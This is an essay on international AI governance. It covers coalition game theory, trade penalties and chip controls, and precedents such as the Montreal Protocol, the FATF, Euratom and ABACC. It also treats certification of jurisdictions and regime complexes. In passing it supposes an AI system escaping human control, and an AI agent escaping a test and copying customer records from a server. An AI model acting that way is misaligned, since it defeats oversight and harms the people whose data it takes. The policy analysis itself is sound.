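A state that adopts the rules alone gains 1 and loses 3.5, a net loss of 2.5, so it does nothing. If all ten states adopt them, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, a net gain of 6.5. But a state that dropped its rules while the other nine kept theirs would gain 9 and lose nothing.

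Barrett assumes that members decide together, keep their promises, and adopt the rules only if they would be better off than with no rules. Three members would each get 3 and give up 3.5, so they would not adopt the rules. Four would each get 4 and give up 3.5, leaving each 0.5 better off.

A coalition of four holds together because it needs every member. If one left, the other three would drop the rules, and the one that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. The coalition doesn't grow because a fifth state already gets 4 from the members' efforts without contributing. If it joined, it would get 5 but bear a cost of 3.5, leaving it with 1.5. A coalition of five or more would shrink for the same reason, since any member could leave and the rest would carry on. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit.

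The ten states together gain 26 out of a possible 65. The six outsiders gain 4 each and the four members only 0.5 each, so every state would rather others founded the coalition.

Barrett's most discouraging result is that many states can sustain full cooperation in this model only when they have little to gain from it. If the rules cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, the stable coalition would include all ten states, but full cooperation would gain them only 5 in total.

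### Strict rules and reluctant members

The rules in this example are fixed, but real members also decide how strict to make them. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO (the UN's food and agriculture agency), works through a case with ten identical countries that share a polluted resource. Without an agreement, each country cuts 40 units of pollution. Each member would cut 80 units in a group of two, 120 in a group of three, and 400 in a group of all ten, because members take account of the benefits to the whole group. Each new member therefore increases the cut that every member makes.

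In that case a third country does equally well inside or outside the agreement, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 inside and 6,200 outside, so it stays out. The three members and seven free riders get about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation.

Political scientists have worried about a different problem, that reluctant members dilute the rules. Suppose eleven states vote on how many days evaluators should get to test a model before its release. The strictest state wants 110 days, the next 100, and so on down to 10. A majority vote among all eleven would settle on the middle state's preference of 60 days, while the five strictest states voting alone would settle on 90.

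In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) therefore see an advantage in starting with the keenest states and admitting others in sequence, according to their preferences. A state that wanted 20 days would have to wait to join until it wanted something closer to 90. The European Community began in a similar way, with six founders that integrated their economies further than some other Western European countries would have accepted.

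In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) points out that this argument depends on every member following the same rule. Many treaties instead set different limits for different countries. In his numerical example, four keen states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth, less willing state would emit 2. A treaty among all five lets the fifth state cut by only a third and brings the total down from 6 units to about 2.2. If the keen states leave it out, the total is about 3.5. The keen states also cut their own pollution more when the fifth belongs, because it makes cuts in return.

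Gilligan acknowledges an important limitation of his model, which rules out free riding because no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts it. The fifth state would have been slightly better off if the other four had gone ahead without it. His result therefore shows that the others gain by including a reluctant state, but it doesn't explain how to make that state join.

An AI agreement could set different duties for different members. Countries without frontier developers might only have to report incidents and watch for smuggled chips, which would add members without weakening the tests for anyone else. Lighter duties would help much less if they were needed to bring in the United States or China, because the agreement would then be weakest where companies train the most dangerous models.

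Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that the idea of a trade-off between depth and participation is too simple, because depth has several parts. An AI agreement could set exact deadlines for incident reports but leave inspections for later, and a government that feared inspections might accept it.

Timing may matter as well. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth applies to a group of countries' first trade agreement, but expect it not to apply to follow-up agreements. Another theoretical paper, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, compares narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that don't, and shows that a coalition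 can start small and grow large if its members cooperate only partially. This is some comfort to founders of a small group, though the result comes from a model rather than an actual treaty.

### Making it costly to stay out

A coalition can also make joining more attractive by denying outsiders something they want. Suppose the four members refuse to sell chips to the other six states, and each outsider loses 3 as a result. The fifth state still gets 4 from the members' safety rules, but its net gain falls to 1. It would get 1.5 as a member, so it joins.

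A state that joins gives up 3.5 and adds 1 to its own safety, so joining leaves it 2.5 worse off overall. If it would lose more than 2.5 by staying out, joining is the better choice whether the coalition has four members or nine, and the coalition grows to ten. No state benefits from leaving the full coalition either, since a member gains 6.5 and a deserter would get 9 minus the 3 it loses by being outside, or 6.

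In practice, four countries that refuse to trade with an outsider can usually do it less damage than nine. Suppose each member's refusal causes an outsider a loss of 0.6. Four members then impose a loss of 2.4, which is just too little to make outsiders join, so the coalition stalls. Five would impose a loss of 3, which is enough to bring in everyone else. The founders could therefore restart growth by giving a fifth state a little over 0.1 to join. Once a sixth had followed, the fifth would want to stay without the payment. A coalition may thus look stuck for years and then grow quickly after one more country joins.

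A rival bloc can stop this growth. If outsiders lose 3 from exclusion but the rival supplies chips and models worth 1 to them, their net loss is 2, so they stay out and the coalition is back to four members. The rival could achieve the same result by punishing countries that join. Pax Silica and WAICO are not yet safety coalitions, but they give poorer countries a choice of suppliers, which would weaken any safety coalition's threats.

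*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) tested penalties with real economic data. Members of its imaginary club set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus, a Yale economist, divided the world into 15 regions and tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with each of 11 tariffs, from zero to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, a computer started with one set of members and moved randomly chosen regions into or out of the club. It kept a change if every region that switched was better off, and stopped when it could find no group whose members would all benefit from switching.

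Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 2% or 3% was enough to bring in every region. In one example at that price, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining with no tariff and gain $44.1 billion a year by joining with a 4% tariff.

Clubs that required a higher carbon price were much harder to sustain, because the cost of complying rises steeply with the price while the penalty for staying out does not. At $50 a ton, a 5% tariff still achieved over 90% of the possible gain. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, so few joined the $100 club that the world's average carbon price ended up lower than in the $50 club.

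Nordhaus also ran simulations that started with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no penalty for staying out. The coalition collapsed in every one.

These results depend on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate because governments have changed trade law to forbid it, but the United States and China could both retaliate severely. He also assumes that there is only one club to join, while the United States and China each have their own group of partners. The main simulation also covers only a single period, a simplification Nordhaus later took up in *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021).

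### When one reckless developer is enough

The examples so far assume that every adopter adds some safety. Suppose instead that the rules give each state a safety benefit of 10 if all ten states adopt them, and nothing if even one refuses, because one reckless developer could harm everyone. A coalition of nine would then get no protection, though each member would still give up 3.5.

This problem is in some ways easier. If nine states have adopted the rules, the tenth gains 6.5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it has no reason to free ride. The treaty could take effect only when all ten have ratified it, so that no state would risk anything by signing early. But any state that suspected another of cheating would expect to lose 3.5 by following the rules, so verification matters more here than penalties. One government that didn't believe in the danger, or would accept it for the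 sake of a military lead, could also ruin the agreement for the other nine.

Most real risks lie in between. Suppose each state without rules has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over a decade, independently of the others. With ten such states, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65%. If nine adopt rules that work perfectly, it falls to 10%. If each state's chance were 90%, nine adopters would only reduce the risk from near certainty to 90%. A partial coalition protects people well unless the remaining outsider is very dangerous. That state could become more dangerous if careless developers moved there to avoid the rules.

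Each country that makes its developers watch for fraud, influence campaigns and ordinary cyberattacks generally prevents some harm, even if others do nothing. But if model weights could help a novice make a pathogen, one developer publishing them is enough to create the danger, even if every other country prevents such releases. An AI system that escapes human control poses the same problem if it is capable enough to do damage worldwide. Theft of weights is similar, because a model kept in several countries is only as secure as the worst-guarded copy.

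Other benefits are easier to organise because members can withhold them from non-members, which prevents free riding. For instance, a small group that shares good confidential warnings about flaws in banking software could attract members without punishing anyone. This is a good reason to start with incident sharing, although members may have to share a warning more widely if withholding it would endanger people elsewhere.

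### How the Montreal Protocol reached every country

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. When the treaty took effect in January 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community. Gilligan notes that this small group accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption. By 2009 every country had ratified the treaty, according to the WTO.

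The treaty gave outsiders a strong reason to join. From January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members, as UNEP's *Article 4* sets out, and they later extended the ban to other chemicals. Members also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members. The International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* adds that the restrictions cover devices containing the substances, and that members can suspend a country that breaks the rules. A refrigerator maker in a non-member country stood to lose most of its foreign customers.

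Barrett argues that the benefits of banning CFCs were so large compared with the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. In the ten-state example, this is like lowering the cost from 3.5 to less than 1. He therefore doubts that clever diplomacy explains the treaty's success. Rich countries had no free-riding problem among themselves, but they had to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty and persuade poorer countries to join.

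The trade bans dealt with production. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and a 1990 decision added money to help them switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The threat of trade bans alone might not have persuaded two countries with such large home markets.

Frontier AI doesn't have the same favourable starting point. The United States keeps its federal testing scheme voluntary, so its government evidently doesn't think strict rules are worth the cost regardless of what other countries do. Cheating on the ozone treaty is also easier to detect, because air monitoring can reveal banned emissions but not a secret training run. In 2018 scientists measuring the air noticed that somebody was producing a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

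The treaty let members trade with a country that had not joined if they found that it followed the rules. Taiwan can't join UN treaties, but it adopted the controls. An AI coalition would need a similar arrangement for Taiwan and its chipmakers.

### How money-laundering rules spread

The Financial Action Task Force, Tom Wheeler's main precedent for enforcing AI standards, spread its rules without a treaty. It began with the G7, eight other countries and the European Commission. In 1990 it published 40 recommendations, including that banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. More than 200 countries and territories have since promised to follow its standards, most of them through regional groups. China, Russia and India eventually became full members, so a group of rich democracies expanded to include their rivals.

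In the task force's peer reviews, officials from several countries study another country's laws, visit it, and question its banks, police and prosecutors. They then publish grades for the laws and for how well the laws work. A country with serious weaknesses gets time to correct them. If it doesn't correct enough of them, the task force may put it on a public "grey list", and the worst cases go on a blacklist.

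Private banks then impose most of the penalty. They face fines at home if they handle dirty money, so they check customers from listed countries more carefully or turn them away. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. The task force listed 23 places as uncooperative in 2000 and 2001, and by late 2006 it had removed all of them after they made reforms.

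This history closely fits the example of the ten states. Requiring banks to identify their customers burdens a country, but losing easy access to dollars and foreign banks harms it much more. No rival bloc offered a good replacement for the dollar. The penalty has worked badly against North Korea and Iran, which were already under heavy sanctions and had less to lose.

The task force has been less successful at making the rules effective. Its own 2022 review found that about three quarters of countries had satisfactory laws, but many were poor at using them. Disciplining a large member is also difficult. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's requests.

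Peer review would transfer to AI fairly easily. Officials from Japan and Canada could visit Britain's testing institute, repeat some of its work and publish a grade for the country's whole system. The reviews would have to happen much more often than the task force's, which come years apart. Like an adequacy decision, a good grade would provide little information about a developer's secret work.

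### Chips, models and markets

Access to advanced chips is the closest thing in AI to access to dollars. For the Gulf states, losing it would probably be worse than adopting safety tests. A country that needs only a few thousand chips could rent computing power or buy from a smuggler, so the threat of losing access would matter less to it.

Refusing to sell chips also costs the members money. Nordhaus stresses that penalties are more credible when they benefit the countries that impose them, as small tariffs can. Nvidia loses revenue when the US government blocks its sales, so it has good reason to lobby against the rule. A coalition could instead sell to outsiders at a surcharge, which would raise money but would not prevent a dangerous training run. President Trump announced something similar in December 2025. He said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the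 US government received 25% of the revenue, but he did not ask for safety tests.

A coalition can easily withhold its models from outsiders, because a developer can close an account in seconds. But outsiders could use free Chinese models for most purposes. After the American order of June 2026, a promise of access will attract members only if they can rely on it.

A rule that members buy only tested models would put more pressure on companies than on governments. It is the closest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's import bans. It would have less effect on a Chinese developer with a huge home market, and almost none on one that gives its model away.

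In a later paper, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Milder measures might avoid some of these problems. Members could publish a list of countries where nobody tests frontier models, and require their cloud companies to ask more questions of large customers there. The companies would do most of the checking, as banks do for the task force. A country could get off the list by passing a review.

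### Whether exclusion backfires

Jeffrey Ding's objection to chip controls applies to other penalties too, since any excluded country has a reason to make its own version of what it has lost. In the example, an outsider loses 3 if excluded, and it joins if that loss is above 2.5. If its own industry replaces a tenth of the original loss each year, the loss falls to 2.7 after one year and 2.4 after two, which is too small to make it join. If the country has not joined by then, the coalition will have gained nothing from it and will face a new supplier that could help others stay out.

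Something similar happened with nuclear technology. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, foreign suppliers restricted its access to reactors and fuel. India kept building its own reactors and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the suppliers granted it an exemption in 2008.

Evidence from American chip controls is more mixed. The United States imposed broad controls on sales to China in October 2022. China had set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, but its efforts grew after the controls. A third fund, announced in 2024, had about $47 billion, roughly as much as the first two together. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine, which ASML has never been allowed to sell to China. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, but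 people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

China has also begun to refuse some of the chips it can get. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the *Financial Times*. If a coalition later offered chips as a reward, Beijing might decline them to protect its own industry.

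Yet China's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's, according to estimates Anthropic cites. So far, the controls seem to have increased China's effort much more than its production. Their effect on Chinese models is harder to judge, because Chinese developers found ways around the controls and nobody knows how they would have done with unlimited supplies.

The controls are also a poor test of whether a penalty can make a coalition grow, because China could not end them by adopting safety rules. The US government wanted to slow China's military and its most advanced AI. A country that expects to be excluded whatever it does has good reason to build its own chips and no reason to accept inspections. The ozone treaty's members, by contrast, offered to resume trade with any country that followed the rules.

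Amodei's plan combines the two approaches, since he wants the coalition to admit more countries while it keeps chips from adversaries. This could work for countries that the founders are willing to admit. With China, it would mainly give the founders more time. If they wanted China to join eventually, they would have to say in advance which tests and inspections would end the restrictions, and be prepared to honor that offer. American officials would reasonably object that China might take the chips and break the rules, so the founders could not safely make the offer until they had a way to check China's compliance.

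## How regional coalitions could work with a global agency

A coalition that offered China chips in return for inspections would need inspectors both sides trusted. A small group of allies can't easily supply them, and a global agency would take years to build. But a coalition and an agency can share the inspections. Regional inspectorates in Europe and South America have checked nuclear material alongside the IAEA for decades. Proposals for AI range from a similarly close partnership to a loose network with no central body.

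### Euratom and the IAEA

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) had its own nuclear inspectors before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. When its members without nuclear weapons joined the treaty, they also had to accept IAEA safeguards. They wanted to avoid two complete sets of inspections, but countries outside Western Europe didn't want the Europeans to certify their own compliance. The Soviet Union had objected to such "self-inspection" during the treaty negotiations.

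Seven European states, Euratom and the IAEA signed a compromise on nuclear inspections in 1973. Under the text the IAEA published that year, Euratom collects records from the plants, keeps the accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly report of changes. Euratom's inspectors visit the plants, and IAEA inspectors join some of these visits. The IAEA inspectors mostly watch, but they also make independent measurements and can carry out a check themselves when it is essential and urgent. Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers from the joint visits and its reports on the visits it makes alone. Euratom can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where the IAEA may read them but not take them away.

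The agreement required both organisations to avoid needless duplication, but they did a great deal of work twice. Two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, give examples in *Safeguards in the European Union*. In 1990 the agency took more than 300 samples of nuclear material in these countries and Euratom probably took at least as many, when half the combined total would have been enough. Each organisation was developing its own video surveillance system. At one fuel plant the IAEA alone was spending 650 person-days a year.

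In 1992 the two organisations agreed on "one job, one person". A single inspector would do each task, with quality checks so that both organisations could rely on the result. They also began to share laboratories and training, and replaced some visits with cameras. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA, told its board that the agency could accept a partnership but not delegation, because it had to see all the necessary information and reach its own conclusions.

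The IAEA's effort in these countries fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200. Thorstensen and Chitumbo were describing their own organisation's reform, and the closure of two large plants explains part of the fall. Still, the effort at one German plant dropped from 450 days to 65, so there was clearly a lot of waste, which was not dealt with until 19 years after the agreement was signed.

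Under this arrangement, Euratom's members had to trust officials from neighbouring countries, which was easier because they already shared laws and a court. Other governments needed to trust only the IAEA's own measurements.

The EU's AI Office could play a role like Euratom's. A global agency could send observers to some of the Office's model evaluations, repeat a sample of the tests and read confidential documents in Brussels. However, the agency would need excellent evaluators of its own to repeat the tests.

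### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were rivals when they began to cooperate on nuclear energy. Both had military governments and advanced nuclear programmes, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) traces how they came to inspect each other. They settled a bitter dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979, and their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year. Engineers and technicians from the two countries started to meet. After both countries returned to civilian rule, a working group met monthly, alternating between them, to design a common system for tracking nuclear material.

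In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The inspectors have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear sector and work for ABACC during missions, so they usually know the technology well. The two countries split the budget of about $5 million a year equally. ABACC covered 75 sites in 2021, at a cost of less than $70,000 each.

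*30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 3,200 inspections by ABACC staff, including 114 in the first year of the pandemic. When staff can't explain a discrepancy, they report it to a four-member commission, which informs the country concerned, and that country must then correct the problem. But Brazil and Argentina each appoint two of the commissioners, so half the commission would represent the government under suspicion.

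If Argentina and Brazil ever agreed to overlook each other's violations, the IAEA would have a chance to notice. In December 1991 both countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement under which both agencies inspect and each must reach its own conclusions. The agencies avoid much of Euratom's early duplication by planning equipment purchases together and sharing the equipment under about 40 sets of agreed procedures.

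Argentina and Brazil had a regional system before they became full members of the global one. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Dunlap credits ABACC with creating the trust that made this possible. But the regional system has also given the two countries a reason to refuse stricter global rules. Neither had signed the Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear work, when the main nuclear exporters accepted the four-party agreement as an alternative in 2011.

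ABACC officials told Dunlap that its founding depended on compatible technical systems, trust between politicians and soldiers, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. Few pairs of rivals have all three. Dunlap doubts the model would work on the Korean peninsula or in the Middle East, where one side has nuclear weapons and the other does not.

The United States and China are more evenly matched in AI than those pairs are in nuclear weapons, but they have little confidence in each other. They could copy the monthly meetings of technicians, who might agree on how to count chips and record training runs long before either government let inspectors in. Borrowing inspectors from industry would be a mistake, because an American engineer who learned a useful training method in a Chinese laboratory could bring it home without copying any files. Staff from government testing institutes would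 be a safer choice, though they could also take home what they learned.

### Certifying states instead of companies

A global agency could also leave the inspection of companies to national regulators and check only the regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, usually states along with their laws and regulators. Members would restrict trade in AI products and chips with any state that lacked a certificate. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major states could found the organisation and use the trade rules to encourage others to join.

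Suppose Chile wants a certificate. It passes a law that requires a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, run a company that trains large models, or operate a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. (The proposal gives these figures as examples. The training figure is a tenth of the threshold in European law.) The law also bans data centres from renting computing power to unlicensed developers. Assessors from the organisation read the law, then visit Chile to check whether its regulator has the staff and powers to enforce it.

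If Chile has too few specialists, it can ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly, while Chilean courts still impose any penalties. Chile gets its certificate, and its companies can sell AI products in every member state. In return, Chile must ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified states, and it may also have to stop exporting chips to them.

Three years later, the assessors discover that a Chilean data centre has been renting thousands of chips to an unlicensed developer, and that the regulator knew. The organisation first offers help, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did after a poor audit result for Kyrgyzstan in 2016, when experts from four countries went there to train officials. Chile does nothing, so it loses its certificate. A Chilean company that sells AI software to Canadian mines is now shut out of Canada, even though it broke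 no rules, and the country's data centres can't buy new chips. These companies now have good reason to press their government to fix the regulator.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators rather than individual airlines. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country passes if its authority licenses and oversees airlines according to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The United States can bar the airlines of a country that fails. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Bangladesh as failing and China as passing, which suggests that a country can pass despite a political rivalry with the United States. China recognises foreign pilots' licences that meet ICAO's minimum standards.

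Trager and colleagues would strengthen the system by making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from uncertified states would lose its own certificate. This punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. In most agreements, governments must find the political will to punish a violator, and each hopes that another will do it. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, notes that the certification arrangement would not need a treaty, since each state could write the restrictions into its own law.

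The same rule makes the system fragile. If a large market such as the United States left, the other members would have to stop trading with it in AI or lose their certificates. Most would probably change the rule instead. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such an exit could start a cascade that ended the stricter agreement.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. Customs officers can turn away an aircraft, but they can't tell whether an uncertified model wrote part of a washing machine's software. So many programmers use AI that a literal ban could cover nearly all modern software. A narrower rule covering only frontier models and services that run on them would be much easier to enforce, but it would put less pressure on countries that export other goods.

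Domestic regulators would handle the companies' secrets, which makes the proposal easier for the United States and China to accept than foreign inspections. But outsiders would have to trust those regulators to be honest. If the American regulator approved a dangerous training run, the organisation might see only a well-written law and a competent office. The organisation might also lack the knowledge to set good standards, because developers and their governments would hesitate to share the newest training methods. The proposal also excludes military AI, so a government could move a sensitive project to its defence ministry.

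In 2023 Trager and colleagues expected the leading AI states to adopt licensing and liability laws in the following years, and the organisation was supposed to harmonise those laws. The United States has since chosen a voluntary scheme, so it would not qualify for a certificate. The trade restrictions might survive a legal challenge, because world trade rules allow exceptions for safety and national security if the measures are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. But few governments would want to test this by banning American AI.

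Trager and colleagues suggest that a global organisation could set minimum certification standards while a club of aligned states applied stricter ones among its members. A state outside the club, such as Chile, could then keep its global certificate without meeting the club's rules on matters such as sharing confidential test results.

### Many bodies without a centre

A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions that deal with the same subject, with none in charge of the others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI governance will develop this way. Its main precedent is climate policy, which involves the UN climate treaty, a scientific panel, development banks, the G20 and networks of cities.

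The paper gives practical reasons for this approach. AI poses several problems, and an institution that is good at assessing science may be bad at distributing computing power. Membership can vary with the task, so a few allies could share sensitive tests while every country discussed the evidence. Governments can also begin with voluntary agreements instead of waiting for a treaty.

Kerry and colleagues model their "network of networks" on the internet, which has no central governing body and can send data by another route if one cable fails. They argue that if one forum is deadlocked, another can likewise carry on, and that governments can see which experiments work. They think agreements should start with the countries that matter most for each problem and then expand to others. Rules on military AI, for instance, would have to start with the United States and China.

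The comparison with the internet has a weakness, because a backup body protects against another's failure only if it has the same powers. A second cable can carry the complete message when the first fails, but several voluntary codes can't replace an inspection, and at present nobody has the power to verify a frontier training run in another country. Kerry and colleagues themselves note that the internet's loose governance left security problems that engineers had to fix later.

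Carnegie's paper warns that a regime complex can leave gaps and contradictions, and that governments unhappy with one institution can turn to another, which political scientists call forum shopping. Rich countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted discussing it in a UN trade body where developing countries had more influence, moved it to a specialised agency and then took it to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over developing countries' protests. A government that disliked compulsory AI audits could similarly choose to discuss safety in a forum that didn't have audits on its agenda.

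Tanner and colleagues report that an unnamed speaker at a private discussion in July 2026 suggested the UN could reduce the confusion by acting like the conductor of an orchestra. The UN would use its relationships with existing institutions to coordinate them and would not create new frameworks. For example, it might ask the OECD, the testing network and the European Commission which incidents each records, publish the gaps, and look for a volunteer to fill them.

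Coordination is a realistic job for an organisation with no inspectors and little money, but neither the G7 nor Pax Silica has agreed to follow the UN. The General Assembly has also given the Global Dialogue a mandate for only one more meeting, in May 2027, so governments would have to renew that mandate before the Dialogue could coordinate anything for long.

### The argument over centralisation

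Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared the records of central and scattered institutions. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

A strong central body can prevent contradictions between international agreements. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Ozone negotiators were making climate change worse, and no environmental body had the authority to stop them. Governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016. The WTO, by contrast, is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

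Centralisation can also make participation easier. In about six weeks of summer 2026, a government that wanted a say on AI could have sent people to the UN Dialogue and two other UN meetings in Geneva, then to Shanghai for a conference and a series of Asia-Pacific events. The United States and China have enough staff to attend all of these, but a small country with two AI specialists doesn't, and neither do most charities.

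However, central bodies are slow to build and change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be especially difficult because a few states have far more at stake than the others, and companies know more about it than governments do. By contrast, 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month in 1944, but they broadly agreed on what they wanted from civil aviation.

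Another danger is capture, where the companies or states that an institution is supposed to restrain gain control of it. A single agency gives lobbyists a single target, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. They also note that when the work is split among several bodies, powerful companies can afford to lobby all of them. Capture is therefore a good argument for strict rules on conflicts of interest, but it doesn't clearly favour either model.

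The worst outcome they describe, "a fate worse than fragmentation", is a badly designed central body that survives. Governments could cite its existence as a reason to reject better proposals. An AI agency whose founding statute fixed a compute threshold might be inspecting the wrong companies ten years later. Its founders could reduce this danger by making the rules expire unless members renewed them, or by putting each task in a separate agreement that members could replace.

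In 2020 Cihon and colleagues recommended waiting and watching whether existing bodies contradicted one another, cooperated, and moved to fill gaps. As of late 2026, these bodies cooperate on some technical matters, and several governments have signed texts with conflicting aims. The largest gap, verification between rivals, remains open. This strengthens the case for a new institution devoted only to verification, but adds much less to the case for moving standards, testing and aid into the same organisation. The obstacle may also be political. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central body can't settle a power struggle between its members, and may only give them another place to have it.

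### Practical links

Coalitions and global bodies could start connecting their work before anyone settles this argument, most simply by agreeing on a definition of an AI incident. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and copies customer records from a server in Ireland, but nobody is hurt. One regulator might record a serious incident, another a minor one and a third nothing, which would make their yearly totals impossible to compare. New York and California have coordinated their definitions, according to Tanner and colleagues, and the OECD has a classification that others could adopt. A global body could maintain the shared definition while coalition members exchanged confidential details of incidents.

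Governments might agree only on the narrowest definition of an incident, such as one limited to deaths and physical damage. That definition would leave out escapes that did no harm, which are often the most useful warnings. The common form should therefore be a minimum that any regulator can add to.

Mutual recognition of audits would save more money but carry a greater risk. Japan, for example, might accept a report by Canadian evaluators on a new model. To do this safely, coalition members could follow an approach used in aviation. A global body would set minimum standards for the tests, the evaluators' independence and their access to the model, and members would recognise any audit that met them. The global body could observe a sample of audits, as the IAEA does with Euratom's inspections. Each certificate would apply to one version of a model and lapse after a major change.

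Developers would be tempted to take their models to the most lenient country, and that country might welcome the investment. Shipping has had this problem for decades, because owners can register vessels in countries with light rules. Ports respond by detaining ships or refusing them entry. Japan would likewise need the right to repeat a test and suspend recognition, especially since the first joint tests by government institutes produced different scores for the same model. Britain used a similar power in 2015 to stop flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner that had taken off there crashed.

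Suspension would come too late once a model's weights are published, so members should see the full test records before they recognise each other's approval of such a release. Members would also have to give reasons for a suspension, or governments could use suspensions to protect their own developers.

Sharing scientific findings is easier politically, but the UN's panel reviews published research, and the testing institutes know things they can't publish. The IAEA faced a similar problem after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, when it began to consider intelligence from member states. It limited access to that intelligence to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements, and let governments brief the director general privately. It could still check what governments told it.

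The UN panel could appoint a few members to receive confidential test results on the same terms. But governments might share only the findings that embarrassed their rivals, and the panel, unlike the IAEA, has no way to check what it is given. It could at least say publicly how confident it was and which countries had supplied evidence. A leak of the most sensitive test methods would be worse than selective sharing.

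Finally, a coalition could give non-members seats on the committees that write its standards. This would respond to Jordan Ryan's objection that outsiders have no say in rules they are expected to follow. Non-members on these committees could vote on matters that affect everyone, such as how to define an incident, but not on secret tests. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, goes further by giving environmental, social and economic groups equal voting power in its assembly.

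Non-members might have little influence if their seats came without votes or travel money. But if the seats carried too much power, a hostile government could use them to delay the rules or look for technical secrets, as some governments believe states have done at the IAEA. A coalition could limit the damage by letting non-members propose changes and requiring a public answer to each, while leaving the final decision to a majority of members. It would also have to pay for delegates from poorer countries, or the seats would go to governments that could already afford to attend all the other meetings.
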